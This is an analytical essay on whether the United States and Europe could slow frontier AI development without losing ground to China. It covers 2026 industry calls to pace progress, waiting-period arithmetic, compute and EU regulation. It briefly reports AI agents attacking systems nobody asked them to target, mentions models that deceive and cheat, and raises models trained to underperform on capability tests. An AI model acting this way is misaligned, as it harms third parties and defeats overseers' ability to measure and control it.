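The United States has misjudged a rival's technology before. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American officials feared that the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In August 1958, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

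In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians commonly put the true number of operational Soviet missiles at about four. The United States had several dozen, so the missile gap was in its favour.

The early forecasts described how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, but many people thought they described actual production. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates. People judging China's progress in AI now face similar problems. Chinese companies advertise their best benchmark results, and American companies can use fear of China to argue for subsidies, looser rules or protection from competitors.

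The exaggerated fear of falling behind helped create a real danger. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and in October 1961 a senior Pentagon official publicly described how far ahead it was. Many historians think the exposure of Soviet weakness was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year.

Governments can also underestimate a rival, as the United States did before the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Satellites settled the argument about missiles because launch sites were large and easy to recognise. Data centres are large too, and Cottier and Bye could estimate Horinger's computing power to within a factor of about two. But satellite images cannot reveal an unreleased model, or whether the chips in a data centre are running a factory's software or training the next model.

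## Could the United States slow down on its own?

With a lead of about seven months, the United States could slow down for a while and still be ahead of China. The game models leave out this possibility because they only let a country hold back or race. A real government can slow down by two weeks, which would barely affect the race, or by two years, which might well lose it. It would help to know how many months of its lead the country would lose under each measure. In 2026 several American AI companies asked for a slower pace, and two of them said they had slowed down themselves, so there are now some real proposals to assess in this way.

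### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The total later passed 1,300, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank.

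The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down if that became necessary. It did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, under rules that applied to every company, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals. This is a smaller version of the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, except that American companies have a government that can enforce a deal among them.

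Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down now. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

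He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. He wrote that studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyber attacks, so researchers can learn from them how such behaviour arises. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

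His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need government help, since some agreements of this kind could be illegal.
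3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for a slower pace. Garekar (2026) wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that leaders at Google supported it too.

### The answer from Washington

President Trump rejected the idea almost at once, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Speaking at his golf resort in Ireland on 13 September, he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) also quoted him as saying that "we can put guardrails" on AI, but that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reported his view that the country needed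 only a "SMART PRESIDENT".

House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium for fear of losing to China and wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer. His reply did not address the problem executives had just explained, which was that they needed the government's help to slow down together.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. Other critics thought Amodei had conceded too much to the race argument. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but found the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He argued that Amodei had not shown how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, or why models should matter more than factories, energy and alliances.

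Neither Trump nor Johnson estimated how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. Their own government had already slowed American companies that summer. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures delayed access to finished models, which reduces a country's lead less than delaying training does. But they show that the government can hold back an American AI company within weeks.

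### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and pace the most advanced development. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum, leaving states free to go further. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they had obeyed the law.

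The limit on self-improvement would be a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use that model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the period. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version on its own.

It had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it does what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that the delay was "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

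Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining another model and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Evaluators embedded in the company could find out.

Another reader explained why a company that fears AI might keep building it. Suppose Anthropic thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic wins the race and a 60 percent chance if a competitor does. If Anthropic has an even chance of winning, the overall chance of a good result is 70 percent, and dropping out would lower it to 60. But this assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make its competitors hurry. If the added competition lowered both chances by more than 10 percentage points, a good result would be more likely if Anthropic dropped out. Amodei says that Anthropic sets an example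 other companies copy, and that it can do this better as a leading company. Mowshowitz similarly objects that a leading company also encourages the others to race.

### OpenAI's limits and the problem of measuring capability

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, asked the leading companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*) explained that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. Faisal (2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*) reported that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its best models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

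A limit on capability requires a way to measure it. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own unpublished code, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Small changes in the score can therefore accompany large changes in ability.

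Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and two objections. The first was that each company tests its models on its own private code, so a score of 0.76 at one company is not equivalent to 0.76 at another. The second, more serious objection was that the score covers only pretraining. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, had almost the same loss (about 0.904), but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index because of later training. Kaplan argued that if companies agreed to limit only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

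An outside evaluator could solve the first problem by testing every company's models on the same secret text. The second problem is harder to solve, because a limit that covered later training would need a broader test of ability, and developers could train their models to do badly on that test.

Capability limits also affect the lead differently from waiting periods. A limit does not slow a company down until the company reaches it. The company then has to wait until its safeguards are good enough, which could take a week or several years. A government worried about China would accept a waiting period much more readily, because it would know the length of the delay in advance.

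### How much time does each measure cost?

The best available estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported the model's estimates of how long Amodei's measures would delay AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period before a new model may do AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
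|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Under such a rule, a company would have to wait before using each new model, but these waits would delay it by only a few weeks or months in total because the company continues its research with older models in the meantime. Suppose a company could develop its next model in six months with its old AI, or in three months with a new AI that doubles the speed of research. If it has to wait two months before using the new AI, it does a third of the work with the old one during the wait and the rest with the new one in another two months. The project takes four months instead of three, so the two-month wait delays the project by one month.

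More generally, if a new model makes research s times as fast, waiting w months delays progress by w(1 − 1/s) months per generation. For a two-month wait, the delay is less than a week when s is 1.1 and 1.6 months when s is 5. The rule causes little delay while AI helps researchers only modestly, but much more once each new model greatly speeds up work on the next. These delays add up across generations, so the later milestone slips further.

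By contrast, Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low. Researchers can keep testing ideas and improving later stages of training during the delay. So the delay, which Amodei called very substantial, may matter less than the 14-day waiting period, as long as Anthropic keeps to it.

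These figures are medians from very wide ranges. They assume that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

### How much of the lead would be left?

If the United States delays its progress by four months and China continues at full speed, an eight-month lead shrinks to four months. But this assumes that China's progress doesn't depend on America's, when Chinese companies learn partly from American work through distillation, published research and perhaps theft. If the Americans produce new work more slowly, China has less to copy.

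Suppose half of China's progress comes from the United States. During a four-month American delay, that half also falls four months behind schedule, so China's overall progress slips by two months. The United States loses only two months of its lead and is still six months ahead. If k is the share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader, then

remaining lead = original lead − (1 − k) × delay

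The table applies this formula to an eight-month lead.

| Slowdown by the leader | Delay | Lead left if the rival is independent | Lead left if half the rival's progress comes from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, until AI research is automated | 2 weeks | 7.5 months | 7.8 months |
| 60-to-90-day wait, until AI research is automated | 2 months | 6 months | 7 months |
| 60-to-90-day wait, until nearly all white-collar work is automated | 3.5 to 5 months | 3 to 4.5 months | 5.5 to 6.3 months |
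| One-year slowdown | 12 months | None | 2 months |
| Two-year slowdown | 24 months | None | None |

The United States would stay ahead after any of the waiting periods Amodei proposed, even if China copied no American work. It would lose its lead if it waited the extra year or two he hoped for, unless China depended heavily on American work or also slowed down.

The last column is probably too optimistic for short delays. A follower that is eight months behind still has eight months of American work left to copy, so a pause might not slow it at first. Copying would become harder only as the gap narrowed. Nobody has a reliable estimate of k. If American companies delayed training but released their finished models sooner, they would also give China more to copy while they slowed down. To protect the lead, they would need to slow releases too and guard their models' weights, which Anthropic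 gave as one of the main reasons for its six-week delay.

The formula also compares each delay with a race in which nothing goes wrong. Parrack points out that racing has already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. OpenAI has had to notify more than 100 organisations about what its agents may have done to their systems. If a two-month slowdown prevented a setback of the same length, it would not reduce the lead. This is plausible for small delays that companies spend on security and testing, but less plausible for a one-year slowdown, since none of the setbacks so far has lasted nearly that long.

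### Could computing power win back lost months?

Parrack thinks America's main advantage is its computing power, rather than its few months' lead in research. The United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China, so it could slow down and then speed up again. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks may make its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two companies' models are equally good. The gain in speed is smaller than the advantage in computing power because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

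At that speed, a company would gain nine tenths of a month on its rival every month, so it could make up a four-month delay in about four and a half months. Alternatively, it could permanently give up some of its speed. Parrack suggests using twice as much computing power for research as China does and the rest for safety, security and customers. By the same relationship between computing power and speed, American research would still be about 1.4 times as fast as China's.

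But if computing power worked this well, the American lead should have been growing for years, and it hasn't. Copying has presumably cancelled out much of the American advantage. Parrack expects computing power to matter more in future, because AI systems that do research need chips to run on. This is reasonable, but the United States should not count on winning back lost months until its companies get better at keeping their work secret.

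China could also pool the chips of several companies in one national project, which would shrink the 3.5-fold advantage. American companies might not be able to do the same.

Parrack's other point about computing power is easier to defend. Even if Chinese models became as good as American ones, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. If China spent half its computing power on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left as China for everything else. More copies would help with defending computer networks or doing office work, but they would not help much with tasks that a slightly better model could do and no number of weaker ones could.

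### Do safety rules cost the lead?

Most proposed regulation is much milder than a waiting period, yet politicians often object to it for the same reason. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban warned that without it the United States would lose to China, but Congress did not enact it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its premise is that every month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that regulation could bring. He argues that the reasoning depends on three false assumptions.

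Abiri argues that a lead gained by deregulation won't last. His main evidence is that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one in a popular ranking fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On a well-known mathematics test, the gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 in about a year. Like other gaps in test scores, these figures exaggerate the change, and the lead measured in months has been fairly steady. But Abiri is right that the lead is short and that the United States has to keep renewing it. He concludes that countries are accepting permanent risks for temporary benefits. Supporters of racing could reply that a country has all the more reason to protect a lead that can disappear within months.

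**Safety rules slow companies down enough to matter.** Abiri collects counterexamples from other industries, where regulation did little harm or even helped. In Britain, the financial regulator lets companies test new products under supervision, which cut their approval times by 40 percent. Companies that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, though they may have been better companies to begin with. In the United States, the typical review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process.

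The drug example shows that a well-funded regulator with fixed deadlines can work faster. But a 9.9-month review before AI training would still take longer than the whole American lead. Abiri also acknowledges that bad rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share.

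His most relevant example is China, which has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023. The required security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. American companies are therefore competing against regulated rivals, although later Chinese models passed the assessment within weeks.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published by *Astral Codex Ten* in late 2025, estimates how much safety rules would reduce America's lead in AI. The main American proposals would require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities. People at AI companies suggested this would add about 1 percent to the cost of training. Outside audits and chips that report their location might add another 1 percent. An American model that could have been ten times as large as China's best would then be about 9.8 times as large.

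The article also equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. By that estimate, the safety laws would shorten the lead by three to six days, while selling China enough advanced chips to reduce the advantage to twofold would shorten it by eight to 17 months. The 1 percent figure is an informal guess, but even if it were ten times too low, chip sales would shorten the lead far more than the safety laws. It is therefore hard to take seriously a politician who opposes safety testing for fear of losing the lead to China but supports selling it chips.

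Rules on how people use AI could do more damage than rules for the largest developers. The article's example is a Colorado law that requires organisations to assess every year whether the AI they use to make decisions discriminates. A large AI company can absorb the cost of a safety test, but a small business faced with a yearly assessment might decide not to use AI at all.

Abiri doubts that developing advanced AI first makes a country safer overall. He accepts that racing might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, but argues that rivals get the same capabilities a few months later and everyone is exposed to the dangers in the meantime. He expects cyber attacks and disinformation first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control. The break-in at Hugging Face supports part of this argument, since American AI attacked an American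 company without a foreign enemy's help. But if AI does bring a decisive advantage, a few months could be enough to use it.

Abiri makes a good case against scrapping safety rules to stay ahead, but because that position is extreme, his case doesn't extend to every slowdown. Someone could accept audits, testing and liability as precautions that cause little delay and still think a one-year pause would give China the lead.

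### Race, spend part of the lead, or pause first?

The best argument for continuing to race is that the lead will be more valuable later. Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail* argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". A country that used up its lead in 2026 could end up in the most dangerous situation, a close race in the final stage in which neither side dared to be careful.

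As Rendall and colleagues objected, a lead helps only if the leader uses it to work on safety, and the temptation to keep racing would grow as the prize came closer. A president who wanted to use the lead for safety could make that plan more believable by announcing in advance which capabilities or incidents would trigger a slowdown.

Amodei and Parrack would use some of the American lead now to slow down. Amodei thinks the dangerous stage has already begun, because AI is speeding up its own development and current models are good enough to learn from. He would also keep export controls on chips, which slow China down while the United States works on safety. The arithmetic supports a delay of a few months, particularly if American companies protect their models from theft. It is much less certain that a few months would be enough. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very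 small", but Mowshowitz complains that he gives no argument for this.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the world would have to wait for its benefits.

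A pause with a deadline would be less risky than it sounds. If the United States stopped for three months to hold talks with China and the talks failed, a seven-month lead would shrink to four months at worst, unless China sped up in response. But Beijing would have a reason to prolong the talks while it caught up, and Washington would find it embarrassing to walk away. If the talks and the pause lasted more than seven months, the United States could lose its entire lead.

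If the talks failed, Lifland's policy would be much like Amodei's. The United States would go as slowly as its lead allowed and use export controls to lengthen that lead. They disagree mainly about how much time safety work would take. If six more months would be enough, the United States could probably take that time without anyone else's agreement. If the work would take five years, the United States could not slow down for that long on its own, and the main benefit of slowing down first would be a better chance of persuading China to join.

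## Could Europe slow down or regulate without losing out?

Europe is far behind the United States and has no lead over China to lose. Its best-known developer of general-purpose models is Mistral, a Paris company far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. Europe's pace will probably make little difference to who builds AGI first, so the case for racing is much weaker there than in the United States. Europe does risk losing economic growth and reliable access to AI that foreign companies build.

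### A player too small to decide the race

In the earlier RAND example, racing raised a country's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points, which was worth 12. If racing raised Europe's chance from 1 percent to 3 percent, the increase would be worth only 1.2, using the same values for first and second place (A = 100, B = 40).

This leaves Europe with almost none of the temptation to race that creates a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation would disappear if racing cost Europe more than 1.2 in subsidies, or made a disaster slightly more likely. But restraint wouldn't make Europe much safer, because if the United States and China race, Europeans face most of the danger whatever their own governments do. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), made a similar point in June 2026: "we cannot stop artificial intelligence, even with our sound regulations" (quoted in The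 Next Web, 2026).

Nearly all of Europe's payoff comes from B, the value of using AI that somebody else built first. Europe would lose more from a policy that lowered B from 40 to 38 than it could gain by racing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model combines the benefits of developing AI with those of adopting it, and that countries might pursue the two separately. Lagarde in effect recommended this for Europe in November 2025 when, according to The Irish Times' *EU missing the boat on AI, Lagarde warns* (2025), she said it had "already missed the opportunity to be a first mover" and called for removing obstacles to AI's spread.

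### European models, chips and money

In a speech in Vienna in September 2026, Lagarde said the United States had produced 59 notable AI models the previous year, China 35, and France and the United Kingdom one each (Stan, *Lagarde*, 2026). The infrastructure figures below come from EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026).

| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing power, 2026 | 5.1% | 72% |
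| H100-equivalent chips per million people, 2026 | 3,100 | 58,000 |
| Data centre capacity, 2025 | 12 gigawatts | 39 gigawatts |

Relative to GDP, American private investment in AI is up to 19 times the EU's, but European businesses adopt AI at about the same rate as American ones.

Mistral's latest model shows how far a European company can get with few chips. The company released a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights later that month. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral trained the model from scratch in two months on about 4,000 Nvidia chips in Europe. Even if each of those chips did the work of three H100s, they would have less than 1 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2.

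Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 19.7 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether the people who maintain a software project would accept an AI's changes. The best Chinese open model on the company's chart scored 19.3 percent. In blind comparisons, graders preferred Large 4's code to Kimi K3's 64 percent of the time, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's 78 percent of the time. Mistral chose which tests to publicise, and two Chinese models beat Large 4 on one of them, a measure of cyber skills. Still, a European company can evidently keep up with the open models at modest cost, though overtaking the leaders is much harder.

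Europe is short of computing power for several reasons. Microsoft withdrew in October 2026 from a data centre that Nscale was planning in Essex because the site could not get electricity until after 2030, according to 环球零碳 (2026) in *黄仁勋怒批欧洲*. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the ECB, wrote that a data centre takes 24 months to build in the United States and 42 in Germany, mostly because permits and grid connections take longer. But he thought the main obstacle was scattered demand, as 冯 (2026) reported in *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊，德拉吉呼吁欧洲大规模建设AI数据中心*. Investors want long contracts before they pay for a data centre. American cloud companies and AI developers can sign them, while European businesses tend to buy computing power a year at a time.

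The think tank interface likewise criticises the European Commission for focusing on the supply of computing power and neglecting demand. One remedy is for customers to combine their orders. Several European companies, including the chip-equipment maker ASML, have committed to buy computing power from Mistral for several years, which should help it finance a gigawatt of capacity by 2030.

### The danger of depending on others

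If Europe's hospitals, banks and railways run on American models, an American government could threaten to cut off their access. Lagarde called this "leverage of a kind no trade partner has ever held over Europe". Draghi could imagine a future administration demanding changes to Europe's digital rules or taxes in exchange for access to the best models. In June 2026 Lagarde pointed to a weekend when access to the most advanced models had stopped for 90 minutes, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. Europeans had also struggled to get access to Claude Mythos.

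In the RAND model's terms, this is a risk to B. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the United States cuts off access, and that B would then fall from 40 to 10. The expected loss is 3, more than twice what Europe could gain by racing. If a European model good enough for most work would keep B at 30 after a cut-off, the expected loss falls to 1. A company like Mistral can therefore be worth supporting as insurance even if it never comes first, and a model six or nine months behind the best may be good enough for that purpose. Chinese open models offer some of the same protection, but European governments may not want to run hospitals and power grids on them.

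A group that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager proposed that Europe should have 15 percent of the world's AI computing power by 2030, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*. That would be about three times its present share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, projects that the share will be only slightly above 5 percent in 2031 if policy does not change, even though European capacity would grow from about 2 gigawatts to almost 21.

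The forecast also suggests that such a programme need not speed up the global race. Chip factories are running near full capacity, so more chips in Europe would mean fewer elsewhere, mainly in the United States. Europe could protect itself against a cut-off without adding much to the world's total computing power. Europe would still have far less computing power than the United States, which is one reason Draghi doesn't propose a European race for the best model. He wrote that Europe's developers could not currently compete economically with American and Chinese ones, and wanted Europe to control the storage and processing of its own data instead.

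### What the EU AI Act limits

The EU's main law on AI, the AI Act, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Some of its rules cover uses of AI, and others cover the companies that make general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude.

| Part of the Act | Examples of what it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | February 2025 |
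| General-purpose models | Documentation, copyright, risk testing for the strongest models | August 2025 |
| New bans, added in 2026 | "Nudification" apps, AI that generates child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Hiring, education, credit, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Medical devices, lifts | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) |

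The makers of general-purpose models have to document how their models work, follow copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the strongest models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this group.

None of these duties limits how capable a model may be or how soon a company may train the next one. The Act has no waiting period like the one Amodei proposed for American companies. It mostly sets conditions for selling and using AI in Europe. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that it applies to providers anywhere in the world that sell or use AI there. Since most of the strongest models are foreign, most of the extra duties fall on foreign companies. Europe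 can therefore regulate these models without holding back its own developers more than their competitors, at least in the European market.

### From the Draghi report to the Digital Omnibus

A month after the Act entered into force, Draghi published *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report the European Commission had asked him to write. It called for much more investment in AI and other strategic industries, and criticised the EU's many overlapping digital rules. A year later Draghi asked the EU to pause the AI Act's high-risk rules. US Vice President JD Vance added to the pressure in February 2025, when he told Europeans that their regulations had made them "late to the race", as The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* recounts.

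The Commission proposed changes in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the AI part in May 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the high-risk rules to the dates in the table. It also freed machinery makers from following two sets of rules, after lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* calls the deal the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation.

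The delay had practical causes as well as the fear of falling behind. The law firm CMS notes that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities meant to enforce the Act. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply with rules before they knew exactly how.

The EU also left the rules for general-purpose models largely unchanged, gave its AI Office a larger role in enforcement, and banned apps that make intimate images of people without their consent. The National Law Review warned companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a broad pause. Postponing the high-risk rules was fairly sensible for a region that depends on adoption, because they affect many ordinary businesses, while the rules for the strongest models affect a few large developers. But the delay leaves people such as job applicants with less protection. Someone rejected by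 a biased hiring program in mid-2027 will have to rely on older anti-discrimination laws and on data protection law.

### Does regulation explain Europe's lag?

The AI Act itself can't explain why Europe fell behind, because its rules for general-purpose models began to apply almost three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Regulation could still make the gap harder to close, so the cost of the rules matters.

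In 2021 the European Commission estimated that a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to build would need another €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements of the proposed AI Act, and €3,000 to €7,500 for checks. Together these would add 5 to 9 percent to its cost. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, put the total cost at €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's estimate objected that this figure applied the cost to all AI, when only 5 to 15 percent of systems would count as high-risk. Counting only those systems would reduce the total to between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion. These estimates predate the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

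Even €31 billion would be small compared with the possible benefits of AI. Productivity had hardly grown since 2022, and Draghi cited an ECB projection that rapid AI adoption could add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to its growth. In an economy of Europe's size, 0.3 percent is roughly €50 billion, and the gain would accumulate every year. The larger risk is therefore that businesses put off using AI because they find the rules confusing, or that AI companies don't offer them the best products.

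Some products have already reached Europe late:

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Law mainly at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Data protection |

The AI Act caused none of these delays, so postponing its rules would not have prevented them. They also affected only particular assistants, and most Europeans could use ChatGPT in the meantime. A five-month delay to every use of AI would be serious. In the earlier example, where AI eventually raises output by 10 percent, it would cost Europe a total of about 4 percent of one year's GDP.

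The legal scholar Anu Bradford gives the best-known defence of European regulation. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, argues that strict digital rules are not the reason the largest technology companies are American. She names four other causes:

- Europe's digital market is still divided between countries, which makes it hard for a company to grow.
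- Its capital markets provide too little money for growing companies.
- Its bankruptcy laws punish failure and discourage risk-taking.
- It does too little to attract talented people from abroad.

Venture capital figures fit her account. Between 2020 and 2025, 34 percent of American venture capital went to AI, compared with 18 percent in Europe, according to 环球零碳. Euronews' *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU* (2026) describes EU plans to address some of these problems through more integrated capital markets and an optional EU-wide form of company. Member states were still divided over who should supervise the markets.

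The United Kingdom is a rough test of Bradford's argument, because it has left the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act. By the tracker's figures, it has about one and a half times as many AI chips per person as the EU, but only about a twelfth as many as the United States. Its leading AI laboratory, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014. Avoiding the AI Act has not been enough to make Britain a rival to the United States. The comparison is imperfect, since Britain kept most of the EU's data protection law and its companies must still follow the AI Act when they sell in the EU.

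Critics can accept all four of Bradford's causes and still think that regulation makes things worse. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) cites research suggesting that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, moved companies away from radical innovation and towards small improvements. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, but the paper rejects deregulation as a general solution. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues also found in 2022 that, after the GDPR took effect, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half.

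The causes Bradford lists also overlap with regulation. When 27 countries interpret a law differently, the law divides the market. This hurts small companies more than Google, because they have fewer lawyers.

The evidence suggests that regulation is a minor cause of Europe's lag in developing the strongest models, and that money, electricity and scattered demand matter more. Regulation may do more harm to small companies and to the adoption of AI. Europe could relax its rules in those areas and keep the obligations it places on makers of the strongest models without giving up any realistic chance of leading the race.

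### How much influence does Europe have?

Europe might still affect how fast others go, most obviously through its market of about 450 million people. Bradford's earlier work describes the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules everywhere because that is cheaper than making a separate version for Europe. The effect should be strongest for rules about how developers train and test a model, because they usually train it once for the whole world. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, though Meta refused.

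This influence works best when rules are easy for companies to follow. A company told to delay training by a year could instead stop selling its newest models in Europe, which would hurt European businesses without stopping the race. The American legal scholar Huq (2025) doubts that similar rules in different countries are a sign of European power. He expects the conflict between the United States and China to limit such shared rules to less important questions. Meyers and de Streel add that exporting digital rules has often failed to produce successful European companies.

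ASML gives Europe more direct leverage over AI. The Dutch company is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Europe 2031 predicts that these machines will be the main bottleneck on growth in the world's AI computing power, with about 700 in existence by 2031. If the Netherlands stopped exporting new ones, chip makers could keep using those they have, but the supply of AI chips would grow more slowly.

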